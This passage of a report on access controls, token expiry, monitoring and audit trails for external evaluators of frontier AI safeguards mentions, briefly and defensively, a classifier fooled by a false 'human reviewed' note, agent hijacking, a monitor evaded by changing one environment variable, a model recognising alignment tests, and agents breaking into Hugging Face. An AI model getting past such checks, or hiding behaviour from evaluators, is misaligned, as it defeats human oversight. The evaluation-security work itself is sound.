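| Users | Four named testers with separate keys | Shared keys; subcontractors |
| Exceptions | A written request from the lead tester to the developer's head of security, who replies within one working day | Informal changes; approval by the classifier team alone |

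The testers get the threshold because they could work it out anyway. The one-day deadline for exceptions matters because they lose a tenth of the test for each day they wait. All the permissions end on the tenth day.

### What the government institutes received in 2025

Published accounts of real tests contain much less detail than this table. The most detailed are the two that OpenAI and Anthropic released in September 2025 about their work with US CAISI and UK AISI. Both describe wide access that changed as the work went on.

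OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tried again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI built special test configurations in response to UK AISI's findings, so the scope of one round depended partly on the results of the last. This took custom engineering, which may be one reason a developer would offer such access to only a few evaluators.

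Anthropic gave the institutes several early versions of its classifiers and kept providing new ones. It also shared the design of its safeguards, a list of known vulnerabilities, and detailed content rules with examples of prohibited requests. Anthropic says these documents let testers concentrate on promising areas. Among other things, the testers found that material could get past an early classifier if it included a false note saying a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic has since fixed this fault.

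Neither company mentions thresholds, although Anthropic's testers could probably have inferred them from the scores. Neither gives a query limit, says how many people had access, or explains how changes of scope are approved. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and NIST confirms that US CAISI's work identified security issues. These statements broadly support the companies' accounts, but do not show whether the evaluators would have found the same faults with less access.

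The arrangements were voluntary, so a developer could also give evaluators no access at all. In 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. A later test can still find faults, but too late for the developer to fix them before launch.

### Apollo's limited view of hidden reasoning

A developer may worry that raw chain of thought would help a competitor with distillation. But OpenAI let Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for a study of scheming. Gomez and colleagues report that this access was limited in duration and rate, and they treat it as a precedent for showing auditors sensitive material without allowing large-scale copying.

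They do not say what the limit was, and it could have made a large difference to what an evaluator could detect. If a model shows signs of scheming in one run out of 100, an evaluator must read about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With only 100 runs, the chance of missing it is about 37%. Before setting a limit, a developer and an evaluator could do this calculation for the rarest behaviour they want to detect. Three hundred reasoning traces would be of little use to someone trying to copy a model.

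A later Apollo test shows why access to a model's reasoning is worth arranging, since an evaluator who saw only the answers would have been more reassured than the evidence justified. Apollo put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, so its answers gave little sign of sandbagging. But according to OpenAI, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples.

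### What a narrow scope can miss

The main objection to narrowing access is that evaluators cannot list in advance the evidence they will need to find a failure nobody expects. For example, US CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two flaws that might let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites. At first it thought the product's other protections made the flaws harmless. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and this worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

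Permission to test only for ordinary software flaws would have ended that investigation once the flaws seemed harmless, while a test of agent hijacking alone would probably not have found them. UK AISI's work also supports the objection. The institute tested OpenAI's product from end to end and found routes by which harmful material could enter or leave without triggering moderation. The ten-day test above could easily miss such a fault because it sends every message through one endpoint that always runs the classifier.

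The usual reply is that testers can get wider access if they record a reason. Suppose that on day six they find disguised requests that the classifier scores at only 0.1, but the public model refuses to answer them. They can't tell whether the classifier's failure matters, because they don't know what the model would have written if it had answered. The lead tester asks for 200 queries to a helpful-only model over two days, and explains what the team found and why its current access can't settle the question. The head of security agrees, keeps the classifiers for other subjects running, and records the decision. OpenAI's special configurations for UK AISI show that a developer can make this kind of change during a test.

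This answers only part of the objection, because a tester confined to the classifier endpoint would see no sign of a route that bypasses the classifier, and so would have no reason to request wider access. The permission could set aside one of the ten days for exploring the complete product as customers use it, with no particular claim to test. That adds little risk, since the public already has the product.

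The developer can also refuse a request, and may have a commercial reason to do so. The evaluator should therefore be free to publish each refusal with the results, so readers know which questions the evaluator could not answer.

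## How is access limited in time and withdrawn?

For the ten-day classifier test, the developer has set up four accounts, an endpoint and an exemption from account bans. All of these should end on the tenth day, but unless a computer enforces that date, each stays in place until an engineer remembers to remove it.

### From request to deletion

The lead tester first submits a written request naming the testers, the model version and the dates. Once the developer approves it, an engineer can create the accounts but should leave them disabled until the first morning of the test, because enabling them earlier adds risk without allowing any more testing.

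If the testers find on day nine that they need three more days, they should have to ask for them. If access continues until somebody objects, it can be extended without anyone deciding that it should be. The person who approved the original request can check which permissions the team still needs and set a new end date for only those.

The permission then expires on schedule, or the developer revokes it early. The evaluator returns or deletes the material it no longer needs. The developer turns bans back on for the test accounts and shuts down the endpoint, a step that is easy to forget because the endpoint is separate from the accounts. If a helpful-only model keeps running at its old address after the testers have gone, someone else might still be able to reach it with their own login.

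NIST covers most of how access is limited and withdrawn in control AC-2, on account management. According to G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, which reproduces the control, organisations should appoint account managers, specify who may use a system and with what privileges, and require approval for new accounts. Open Security Architecture notes that the current version also requires organisations to coordinate account management with their procedures for staff who leave or change jobs.

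That coordination is harder with outsiders, because a developer knows when its own employee resigns but learns of a resignation at the evaluator only if the evaluator reports it. Hurel and colleagues make termination checklists and offboarding (the steps for removing a departing person's access) a joint responsibility. When a tester leaves, the evaluator might notify the developer and recover the tester's laptop and security key, and the developer might disable the account, cancel its tokens and end any open session.

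### Accounts that disable themselves

AC-2(2), an addition to AC-2, requires systems to remove or disable temporary accounts automatically after a set time. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* includes NIST's explanation that accounts should not be removed or disabled "at the convenience of the system administrator". Charnock and colleagues recommend the same rule for evaluators, and suggest servers that cut off access after an agreed period.

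Under CSF Tools' *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts*, organisations should disable an account within a set time if it has expired, no longer belongs to anyone, breaks the organisation's policy or has gone unused for too long.

NIST leaves the times blank for each organisation to fill in. One audit check for Red Hat computers, listed in Tenable's *Removal of Temporary / Emergency Accounts*, gives temporary accounts 72 hours. A test lasting ten working days would need three renewals under that rule, so a developer would probably choose a longer limit for the account. For the ten-day test, it might fill in the blanks like this:

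| Event | Control | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| The test ends | AC-2(2) | Disable the accounts at 18:00 on day ten |
| A tester leaves the evaluator | AC-2(3) | Disable within one hour of the evaluator's notice |
| A tester stops using an account | AC-2(3) | Disable after two working days |
| Evidence suggests that a tester's access will cause harm | AC-2(13) | Disable within 15 minutes |

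The last row also applies to a tester who has done nothing wrong, because NIST's text on STIG Viewer includes people through whom an adversary will cause harm, such as a blackmailed tester. NIST also calls for close coordination between system administrators, lawyers, personnel managers and the officials who authorise access. Nobody can assemble that group in 15 minutes, so the developer should decide beforehand that one engineer on duty can suspend an account alone and that the others will review the decision the next day.

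The evaluator also needs some protection, because a developer could suspend a tester who has just found something embarrassing. The two sides can agree that the developer will give a written reason for every suspension and extend the test by the number of days lost.

Hurel and colleagues also recommend searching for dormant evaluation accounts. The inactivity limit has to be shorter than the evaluation. A 90-day limit might suit office staff, but it would do nothing during a ten-day test. The search also misses any account that a thief is using. The group that reportedly built websites with Claude Mythos Preview would have looked like an active user. To find such accounts, the developer can compare its list of working accounts with its list of current evaluations and ask about any account that doesn't match one.

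### Tokens, sessions and windows

A tester's account may last ten days, while the credential that opens it lasts only a few hours. Each morning the tester logs in with a password and a physical security key, and the system issues a token, a string of characters that the tester's programs attach to every request. The token expires after eight hours, and the tester has to log in again. An ordinary API key works similarly but may last for months, or until somebody cancels it.

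The developer can also grant extra permissions for a single session, a practice security engineers call elevation. Suppose a tester needs a helpful-only model for two hours on each of two days. The tester's normal token gives access to only the classifier and the public model. On each day, the tester gives a reason and receives a second token, which gives access to the helpful-only model and expires after two hours. A thief would need to steal one of these second tokens to use the helpful-only model, and could use it for at most four hours of the test.

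A fixed red-team window sets the dates on which testers may attack the safeguards. Hurel and colleagues list it among their controls against jailbreaks. It also helps the developer's security staff, because an attack from a test account after the window closes is clearly not part of the test.

### How long a stolen token works

If a token is valid for a time *L* and a thief steals it at a random moment in that period, the thief can use it for *L*/2 on average. That is 4 hours for an 8-hour token and 15 days for a 30-day key.

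Revocation shortens this if somebody notices the theft. If the developer cancels the token a time *D* after the theft, and *D* is no longer than *L*, the thief has on average

*D* − *D*²/(2*L*).

The subtracted term accounts for tokens that would have expired before the developer cancelled them. If *D* is longer than *L*, the token always expires before it is cancelled, so the average stays at *L*/2.

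| Token lifetime | No revocation | Revoked after 7 days | Revoked after 24 hours | Revoked after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 56 minutes |
| 30 days | 15 days | 6.2 days | 23.6 hours | 60 minutes |

A shorter token lifetime helps most with thefts that nobody notices, and evaluators should expect some of those. In the reported Mythos case, the group still had access when journalists published the story. If someone notices the theft and the developer can revoke the token within an hour, an 8-hour token is hardly safer than a 30-day key.

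The delay *D* includes the time it takes to notice the theft, report it and act on the report. If a tester loses a laptop on Friday evening and writes to a mailbox that nobody reads until Monday, the thief has the whole weekend to use the tester's access. The developer's software can add to the delay. Some servers check only a token's signature and expiry date, which is fast, but they keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. Disabling an account may also leave an open session running. NIST's full catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, lists revocation (AC-3(8)) and session termination (AC-12) separately from account management.

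The *L*/2 average holds only if the theft happens at a random moment. A thief who tricks a tester during the morning login gets a fresh token with nearly all of its eight hours left. Malicious software on the tester's laptop could steal each new token as it arrives, in which case expiry would hardly help.

In August 2025, thieves stole login tokens for the Drift chatbot. Hurel and colleagues report that the thieves also took refresh tokens, longer-lived credentials that a program uses to obtain new short-lived ones without a fresh login. Anyone holding a refresh token can keep renewing access until it expires or somebody cancels it. According to the company that supplied Drift, the thieves were looking for further credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service. Cancelling the Drift tokens would not have cancelled those credentials. After a theft, a developer therefore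 has to replace every credential the thief could have read, as well as the one the thief used.

### What withdrawal leaves behind

Expiry and revocation stop new requests but don't affect data that someone has already copied. By the end of the ten-day test, the evaluator may have the results of 22,000 queries and perhaps a working universal jailbreak. Hurel and colleagues therefore include storing such data securely and eventually destroying it among their controls.

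Deleting everything on the last day would prevent anyone from checking the evaluator's results or investigating a suspected leak. Gomez and colleagues give an invented example of an audit finding in which a company's routine deletion removed key data from its incident logs before investigators could use it. The recommendation in their example is to keep flagged sessions for longer, such as 90 days. An evaluator could delete dangerous answers and working attacks once the developer confirms that it has its own copies, but keep the scores and the record of requests.

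Changes to a system can also remain after the permission to make them ends. A backdoor in a connected tool, for example, could let an attacker back in after the evaluator's account closes. Hurel and colleagues consider access to the computers that run a model the hardest kind to detect and revoke. When that access ends, the developer may be safer rebuilding the affected machines than relying on closing the account alone.

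### Credentials, evaluations and model versions

A developer that offers "two weeks of access" may mean that the key lasts two weeks, that the testers have two weeks to work, or that the model will be gone after two weeks. There are good reasons to set these periods separately:

| Period | Example | Reason to shorten it | Reason to lengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential lifetime | 8 hours | A stolen credential stops working sooner | Fewer logins and interrupted runs |
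| Length of the evaluation | 20 business days | The developer can release the model sooner | Testers can design, repair and repeat tests |
| Availability of the version | One year | The developer saves the cost of keeping it usable | Other researchers can check the results |

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need stable access to a model version even after newer ones replace it. Independent teams can then repeat a test, and a developer has less opportunity to publish only its best runs. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major releases came about every 110 days, so a team that takes four months to plan a replication could find that the version it wanted to test is no longer available.

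Credentials can expire during those four months, because the developer can store the version and issue new short-lived tokens when another team asks for them. For someone to repeat a safeguard test, the developer must also store the classifier, its threshold and the other settings, because the same model behind a newer classifier is a different system. It could load the stored files for a week when it approves a replication, rather than keep everything running every day.

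### How much time evaluators have had

The published access periods are mostly short. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, by the government institutes US AISI and UK AISI, describes "a limited period" of access before the model's release in October 2024. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Charnock and colleagues report in one place that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week, and in another that external evaluators had one week. They also report one week for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. In 2026, UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

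Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues describe a range that extends beyond 20 days, but found no company that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20. Their survey used public documents, so it could have missed longer private arrangements. Still, a week is only a quarter of the time their lowest access level calls for.

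Evaluators can get more time when their work does not depend on one release. UK AISI began its repeated rounds of attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards about four months before OpenAI published its account of them. A week of access before launch would leave little time for a second round.

### What a short window prevents

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can run existing tests and try basic attacks, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build software around the model or repeat a failed run. In a five-day test, for example, the testers might spend Monday checking their access, see the model score badly on Tuesday, and discover on Wednesday that their own software was cutting the model's answers short. They could repair the software on Thursday and repeat the test on Friday,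 but they would have no time to investigate a surprising result.

An evaluator with little time can also miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes about 52,000 prompts that put the model in situations where it might deceive people for its own benefit. The company ran half of them without extended thinking, a longer period of reasoning before the answer. The model acted deceptively twice in that half and never in the other. Two cases in about 26,000 prompts is roughly one in 13,000, though two are too few for a precise estimate. At that rate, an evaluator needs about 39,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. At 2,500 runs a day, this takes 16 days, which fits into 20 business days but not into a week.

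The developer could raise the daily limit to 8,000 queries so that the same runs fit into five days. Giving testers the probabilities of output words can also save time, since they then need fewer samples. Extra queries do not help a team that first has to invent a new test, and they do not reduce the time needed to read the results.

Even a long evaluation will miss some dangers. Anthropic gives the example of a model that inserts a security backdoor into code about once in a million requests. By the same calculation, an evaluator would need about three million runs to have a good chance of seeing this, which would take more than three years at 2,500 a day. Ordinary users could send that many requests after release. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about an earlier model, argues more generally that users may find abilities that evaluators missed, because users have much more time and can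 use techniques invented after the test.

### Short credentials inside a long evaluation

A developer can let an evaluation run for four weeks and still make each token expire after eight hours. To see how much this helps, suppose thieves steal a working credential at a rate of *r* per day during an evaluation of *T* days. If nobody notices the thefts, the expected amount of stolen access is

*r* × *T* × *L*/2.

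If one key lasts for the whole evaluation, *L* equals *T* and the expected amount is *rT*²/2, so doubling the length of the evaluation quadruples it. With tokens of a fixed lifetime, doubling the length only doubles it. Take an invented rate of one theft per 1,000 days, and assume that a working credential always exists for a thief to steal:

| Evaluation | Credential | Expected stolen access |
|---|---|---|
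| One week | One key for the whole week | 35 minutes |
| Four weeks | One key for all four weeks | 9.4 hours |
| Four weeks | 8-hour tokens | 7 minutes |

By this measure, four weeks with short tokens is about five times safer than one week with a single key, whatever the value of the invented rate. However, a theft is still four times as likely during the longer evaluation, and some thieves need only minutes of access. Distillation takes many queries, so cutting a thief's access from days to hours makes it much harder. But a thief can download a report on unfixed jailbreaks long before an 8-hour token expires. Short tokens therefore work best when the developer also limits which files each token can access.

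The staff time required depends on whether software or a person approves each new token. Four testers who log in once a day for 20 days log in 80 times in total. If software checks that the permission is still valid, each login may take a minute or two. If someone at the developer has to approve each login and takes half an hour, the testers lose 40 of their 640 working hours. People should approve the permission and any renewal of it, and software should approve the daily tokens.

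Long runs are harder to accommodate. An 8-hour token will expire before a 14-hour test finishes, and if the test runs overnight, the testers may not find out until morning that it stopped. A refresh token would keep it going, but a thief could steal that instead. It would be safer if the test saved its progress so that the team could resume it after the next login. If the test cannot stop partway, the developer could issue a 16-hour token that works only on one endpoint and only for the number of queries the run needs. Someone who stole this token would have eight hours on average to use it, but could send only the remaining queries.

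Even if a developer protects its credentials well, its release date stays the same and it still has reasons to keep evaluations short. Charnock and colleagues point out that short evaluations help developers meet deadlines and take less staff time. A developer that cannot delay a launch could let the evaluation continue afterwards on the same version and fix any faults that turn up.

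## How is an evaluator's use monitored while it happens?

A developer can revoke a stolen token early only if somebody notices the theft. NIST's control SI-4 calls for organisations to monitor their systems for attacks, unauthorised connections and unauthorised use. An enhancement to it, SI-4(20), calls for extra monitoring of privileged users, because people with more access can do more damage. An evaluator with a helpful-only model is a privileged user in this sense.

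### What each side can see

| Activity | Misuse it could reveal | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and devices | A stolen token or a shared account | The developer sees the login; the evaluator knows where the tester was |
| Number of queries | Distillation, or a program running on a stolen key | The developer |
| Topic of queries | Use of the model for something outside the test | The evaluator; also the developer, if the agreement lets it score or read prompts |
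| Changes of configuration | Someone switching off another safeguard or gaining wider permissions | The developer |
| Tool calls | An evaluation agent attacking a system outside the test | The evaluator in full, the developer in part |
| Outgoing network traffic | Data leaving the test computers, or an agent reaching the internet | Whoever runs the computers, usually the evaluator |
| Downloads | Copying of internal reports or test results | The developer sees the download; the evaluator can see where the file goes next |

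Neither the developer nor the evaluator can see everything. If someone logs in as a tester at three in the morning from an unfamiliar laptop, the developer sees the login but doesn't know whether the tester is travelling. The evaluator knows that but may never see the login. Hurel and colleagues similarly divide the work, making the developer responsible for reviewing query patterns and both sides responsible for reviewing session logs and watching for anomalies.

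Tool calls are also only partly visible to the developer. An evaluation agent writes a command, and software on the evaluator's computer runs it and returns the result. The developer's servers handle the command and the result because both pass through the model. But only the evaluator can see what else the command did, such as opening a connection to another company's server.

NIST's examples of suspicious network traffic include large file transfers, connections that stay open for a long time and attempts to reach information from unexpected locations. One of these alone may mean little, so NIST asks organisations, in SI-4(16), to combine what their monitoring tools find. A login from a new laptop followed within minutes by a large download is much more worrying than either event alone. When the developer sees the login and the evaluator sees the file leave its network, they can connect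 the two only if each has a contact who responds to the other.

Evaluators also protect their own systems. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by Britain's AISI, describes regular penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break in with permission. The institute divides its staff into groups, each with a list of named members, and limits access to those who need it. These lists could help with monitoring, because software can flag anyone outside the group who opens a test's files. The paper does not explain how the institute would notice misuse by someone on the list.

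Evaluators also have reason to watch for configuration changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes developers updating a model during an evaluation, or switching to a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded. Alerts about a changed version or safeguard setting should therefore go to the evaluator as well as the developer's security team.

Monitoring software can also fail to recognise the traffic it is supposed to monitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which was then much less likely to be monitored. An endpoint built for one evaluator could have a similar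 weakness if engineers set it up outside the systems that monitor ordinary accounts.

### Why a red team looks like an attacker

A red team is a group of testers who act as attackers. Suppose a red team sends 10,000 queries a day, of which 9,500 are harmful requests and 500 are harmless ones for comparison. The developer runs a detector that looks for unusual queries and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If all 10,000 queries are honest testing, the detector produces 100 false alarms a day, which would take one reviewer more than eight hours to check at five minutes each.

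Suppose a thief uses a stolen token to send ten queries, and the detector catches nine of them. The reviewer gets 109 alarms that day, nine of them real. At the invented rate of one theft per 1,000 days, the reviewer would see about 100,000 false alarms for those nine real ones, or roughly one real alarm in 11,000. Thefts may be even rarer, since Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely. After a few weeks, the reviewer will probably stop reading the alarms carefully.

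A classifier built to find harmful requests does even worse. If it catches 98% of them, it flags about 9,300 of the red team's queries every day, and the thief's ten harmful requests are hard to find among them. A better classifier would not help. One that caught 99.9% would flag about 9,500, almost all of them correctly, but the developer already knew that the testers were sending harmful requests.

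Judging whole sessions instead of single queries reduces the number of alarms. If the red team opens 20 sessions a day and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises one false alarm every five days on average. The developer still needs a way to tell normal sessions from suspicious ones, and it can't rely on how harmful the requests are, because red teams send harmful requests as part of their work.

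### The test plan as the baseline

NIST's SI-4(13) calls for organisations to build profiles of normal activity and use them to tune their monitoring, which can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. An organisation can build a profile of ordinary office work over months, but a ten-day test is too short to establish what is normal. The agreed test plan therefore has to serve as the profile, and the monitor looks for departures from it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that the developer could check embedded evaluators' activity against the approved scope of the review.

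For the ten-day classifier test, the comparison might look like this:

| The plan | A departure worth checking | A possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four testers work from registered laptops between 08:00 and 18:00 | A login at 03:00 from an unknown device | A tester is travelling with a replacement laptop |
| All harmful requests concern biology | Forty requests for malicious software in an hour | A tester is checking whether a jailbreak works on other subjects |
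| The search uses many rewordings of a few requests | Thousands of unrelated questions on every subject | A tester has loaded the wrong set of questions |
| The testers use one endpoint | Attempts to reach a helpful-only model | A program still has an old address in its settings |

The rewordings in the third row help distinguish a jailbreak search from distillation, which needs many different questions. Both could involve the same number of queries, so a query count alone would not separate them.

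Some evaluators already write detailed plans for reasons other than monitoring. AISI says it designs, reviews and approves its experiments before starting work on a new model, mainly to save time and improve quality. Its plans cover the tasks, the scoring and the methods for drawing out a model's abilities, but leave out the final prompts and settings, which testers work out once they have access. A monitor can use such a plan to predict the number and subject of queries, but not their exact wording.

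The monitor can be more exact for the part of a test that uses fixed questions. The evaluator can supply a hash of each question, a short code computed from its text that changes if the text changes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes prompt hashes among the data worth recording. In the ten-day test, the software could check the 1,506 sample questions against a list of hashes without anyone reading them. It could not do this for the 20,000 queries of the search, because the testers write each attack in response to the previous one.

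A departure from the plan is a reason to ask the tester about it, since good testers often follow unexpected leads. If every departure led to a suspension, testers would soon stick to the plan and miss failures that nobody had predicted. When the developer approves an exception, such as two days with a helpful-only model, somebody also has to update the plan in the monitoring software, or the software will flag the approved work.

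A thief or a dishonest tester who has read the test plan can stay within it. The tester might run every approved query and then sell the working jailbreak. The queries would look normal, and only monitoring of the evaluator's files and network might reveal the sale.

### Recording without blocking

The developer can let a classifier score messages without blocking them. In this record-only mode, a message scoring 0.92 still reaches the model, and the system stores the score with the time and the tester's name. Security software has similar settings. NIST says tools that protect a program from attacks as it runs can work in "either a monitor or protection mode". OpenAI came close to this arrangement when it switched off account bans for UK AISI but could still see the flags that an attack triggered.

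Stored scores also let the developer compare thresholds without repeating the test. For example, if 990 of 1,000 harmful requests score at least 0.3, 980 at least 0.5 and 940 at least 0.7, those are the numbers each threshold would have blocked. This works less well for conversations than for single messages. A real attacker whose first message is blocked will change the second, while a tester in record-only mode gets an answer and carries on. The scores of the later messages are therefore weak evidence of how an attack on the full product would go.

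Record-only mode can disturb a test in other ways. If the system waits for each score before it sends the answer, an agent working against a time limit completes fewer steps and looks less capable. NIST warns that monitoring devices can slow network traffic in the same way. The developer can avoid most of the delay by scoring a copy of each message after sending the answer. A settings error is more serious, because the classifier may keep blocking some messages and the evaluator may mistake the missing answers for a lack of ability in the model. The evaluator can check for this before the test by sending harmless messages that the classifier is known to block by mistake.

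AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its queries, because a developer that learned its full method could damage the integrity of later evaluations. The developer could keep each query's score and time but not its text, though a reviewer would then have less information to investigate an alarm.

Record-only classifiers have a further weakness in safeguard testing. Testers look for harmful messages that the classifier scores as harmless, so any they find are recorded as harmless. A thief using the same trick would be just as hard to detect. A second classifier that scores the model's answers could catch some of these cases, because dangerous instructions in an answer may be easy to recognise even if the question was disguised.

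### From an alert to a decision

NIST's SI-4(7) asks organisations to notify named people of suspicious events and to choose beforehand the least disruptive action that would end each one. Asking a person to respond counts as such an action. For an AI evaluation, the two sides might agree on these responses:

| Event | First response | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A tester uses slightly more queries than planned | Software notifies the lead tester, and the test continues | The lead tester |
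| Someone logs in from an unregistered device | Software suspends that token | The developer's engineer on duty, after a call to the lead tester |
| An account sends requests on a subject outside the test | Software slows the account to one query a minute | The engineer on duty, after a call to the lead tester |
| An agent tries to connect to a computer outside the test | Software blocks the connection and halts all runs | The heads of security on both sides |
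| The model version or a safeguard setting changes unexpectedly | The lead tester pauses the test | The lead tester and the developer's engineer |
| The model shows a dangerous ability nobody expected | The testers pause that line of work and tell the developer | Both sides together |

An agent's attempt to leave the test network is a good stop condition because software can recognise it without human interpretation. If the condition were "suspicious behaviour", the two sides would argue about what that meant while the test kept running. Hurel and colleagues recommend that the contract set how many hours the evaluator has to tell the developer about any dangerous abilities it finds.

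Automatic blocking suits events that are rare and clear. If software halted the red team's work for ten minutes after each of the 100 daily false alarms, the team would lose almost 17 hours a day. Human review avoids these halts, but a reviewer might need half an hour, during which someone sending 10,000 queries over a ten-hour day would send 500. Slowing the account to one query a minute during the review limits this to 30, and an honest tester loses at most half an hour.

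Either side should be able to halt a run alone, but restarting it should require both to agree. A mistaken halt wastes some working time, while an agent attacking a stranger's computer may do more damage every minute. The evaluator needs its own way to halt the run because it may see the attack first.

Hurel and colleagues make both sides responsible for notifying each other of incidents. The notification should not go through the account under suspicion, because a thief who controls a tester's email would read it. A phone call to a number agreed before the test is safer. The plan should also name the person who must tell another organisation if an agent has reached its systems.

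Before a restart, the two sides should know what happened, replace any exposed credentials and decide whether the earlier results still count. They also have to decide how to count the halted runs. Suppose an agent attempts a task 100 times, and software halts eight of the runs because the agent tried to leave the test network. It succeeds in 46 of the other 92, a rate of 50%. If the evaluator reports only this rate, readers will not learn that the agent tried to leave the network in 8% of its attempts, which may matter more than the success rate.

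### Watching people and watching agents

A person who misuses access usually leaves clues that a manager can check, such as a login during a holiday, but an evaluation agent can work at any hour without seeming unusual. Prompt injection can also change an agent's behaviour mid-run, even though its credentials haven't been stolen. Each agent should therefore have its own credentials, separate from its operator's.

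Speed makes a larger difference. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 copies of an agent, each making one tool call every five seconds. Together they make 36,000 calls an hour. A reviewer who needs ten seconds to read a call can read 360 an hour, so reading every call as it happens would take 100 reviewers. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to respond to an alert, the agents make another 9,000 calls before then.

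The evaluator can have another AI model read the calls, but such models also make mistakes. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe these agents as often unreliable. A monitor working during a test would have less time than investigators working after the event.

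For agents, the evaluator therefore has to rely more on limits that act before a command runs. A network rule can reject every connection that is not on an approved list, however fast the agent works. The software can also hold a few serious actions, such as installing a program from the internet, until a person approves them. NIST's SI-7(16) limits how long a process may run without supervision, and that supervision can include timers and automated responses as well as people. An evaluator could set a run to pause every 30 minutes unless automated checks find nothing wrong, and to pause every four hours until a person has looked at a summary.

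Recording everything an agent does raises few privacy problems, so in that respect agents are easier to monitor than people. NIST tells organisations to get legal advice about monitoring people. A developer that records a tester's screen all day may also capture the tester's private messages or work the tester does for a competing developer.

### How often monitoring would catch misuse

Very little published evidence shows how often monitoring detects misuse by evaluators. Hurel and colleagues give no detection rates for the controls they recommend and call for real-world data on how well these work. NIST describes what to monitor but does not estimate how much misuse an organisation would catch. METR's test at Anthropic found several unknown vulnerabilities, but it covered monitoring of the company's own agents and did not produce a detection rate. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note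 that Anthropic at first failed to detect cyber incidents that arose during its own testing.

Developers and evaluators could test how well they detect misuse by staging it. NIST asks organisations to test their monitoring tools (SI-4(9)), and suggests testing defences against malicious software by introducing harmless code and checking that somebody detects and reports it (SI-3(6)). During an evaluation, the two heads of security could secretly arrange for a colleague to log in from an unregistered laptop, ask 50 questions outside the plan and download a large dummy file. They would then record whether anyone noticed and how long it took to suspend the account. Gomez and colleagues make a related argument that auditors should examine logging and monitoring in live systems, where they can see whether the controls work in practice.

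A few exercises would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the monitors catch 18 of 20 staged attempts, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Even if they catch all 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. These figures also apply only to the kinds of misuse the organisers thought to stage, and a real thief may try something else.

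## What makes an audit trail complete and trustworthy?

If monitoring misses a theft, investigators may have to reconstruct it months later from the audit trail. They need a trail that records the right details and that nobody has altered. They also need to know that nothing is missing, which is harder to show.

### What an entry contains

NIST's control AU-3 calls for each audit record to show what type of event occurred, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved. A test of AI safeguards needs a few more fields. This could be the entry for one query in the ten-day classifier test, on the second day of the search for a universal jailbreak:

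| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | Query 4,817 |
| Time | Day four, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Person or agent | Tester B, using a program that rewords requests |
| Credential | Tester B's token, issued at 08:03, expiring at 16:03 |
| Model version | Public model, build 7; biology classifier, build 3 |
| Safeguard settings | Classifier blocking at 0.5; account bans off; everything else on |
| Action | Sent a reworded biology request from a registered laptop; text stored separately |
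| Result | Score 0.53; blocked; no answer from the model |
| Approval | Permission 12, search allowance, query 317 of 2,500 for the day |

Under NIST's AU-2, organisations choose which types of event to log and explain why these are enough to investigate an incident. To meet this standard, a log of an evaluator's access should include logins, downloads, changes of settings and requests for wider access, whether or not the developer granted them, as well as queries.

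An entry also needs the details that determine what an action did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a draft internet standard requires a record of the action an agent requested, but not of specifics such as an email's recipient. Similarly, the entry "Tester B changed a safeguard" would be unhelpful without the name of the safeguard and its old and new settings.

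The approval field should point to a decision that covers the action. In a hypothetical case from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's chat window records that a user confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for it. The confirmation shows only that somebody clicked a button in that user's account. If the head of security allows 200 queries to a helpful-only model over two days, the written decision should name the model, the days and the limit, and the testers should be unable to edit it. Software can then check every query against the decision.

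Audit trails for evaluation agents need extra fields. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) separately records the action a model proposed, the command that ran and the change that resulted, because the software around an agent may alter or reject a command. It leaves out the model's chain of thought, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. An evaluator looking for scheming would need permission to keep the chain of thought.

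### Why the safeguard settings matter

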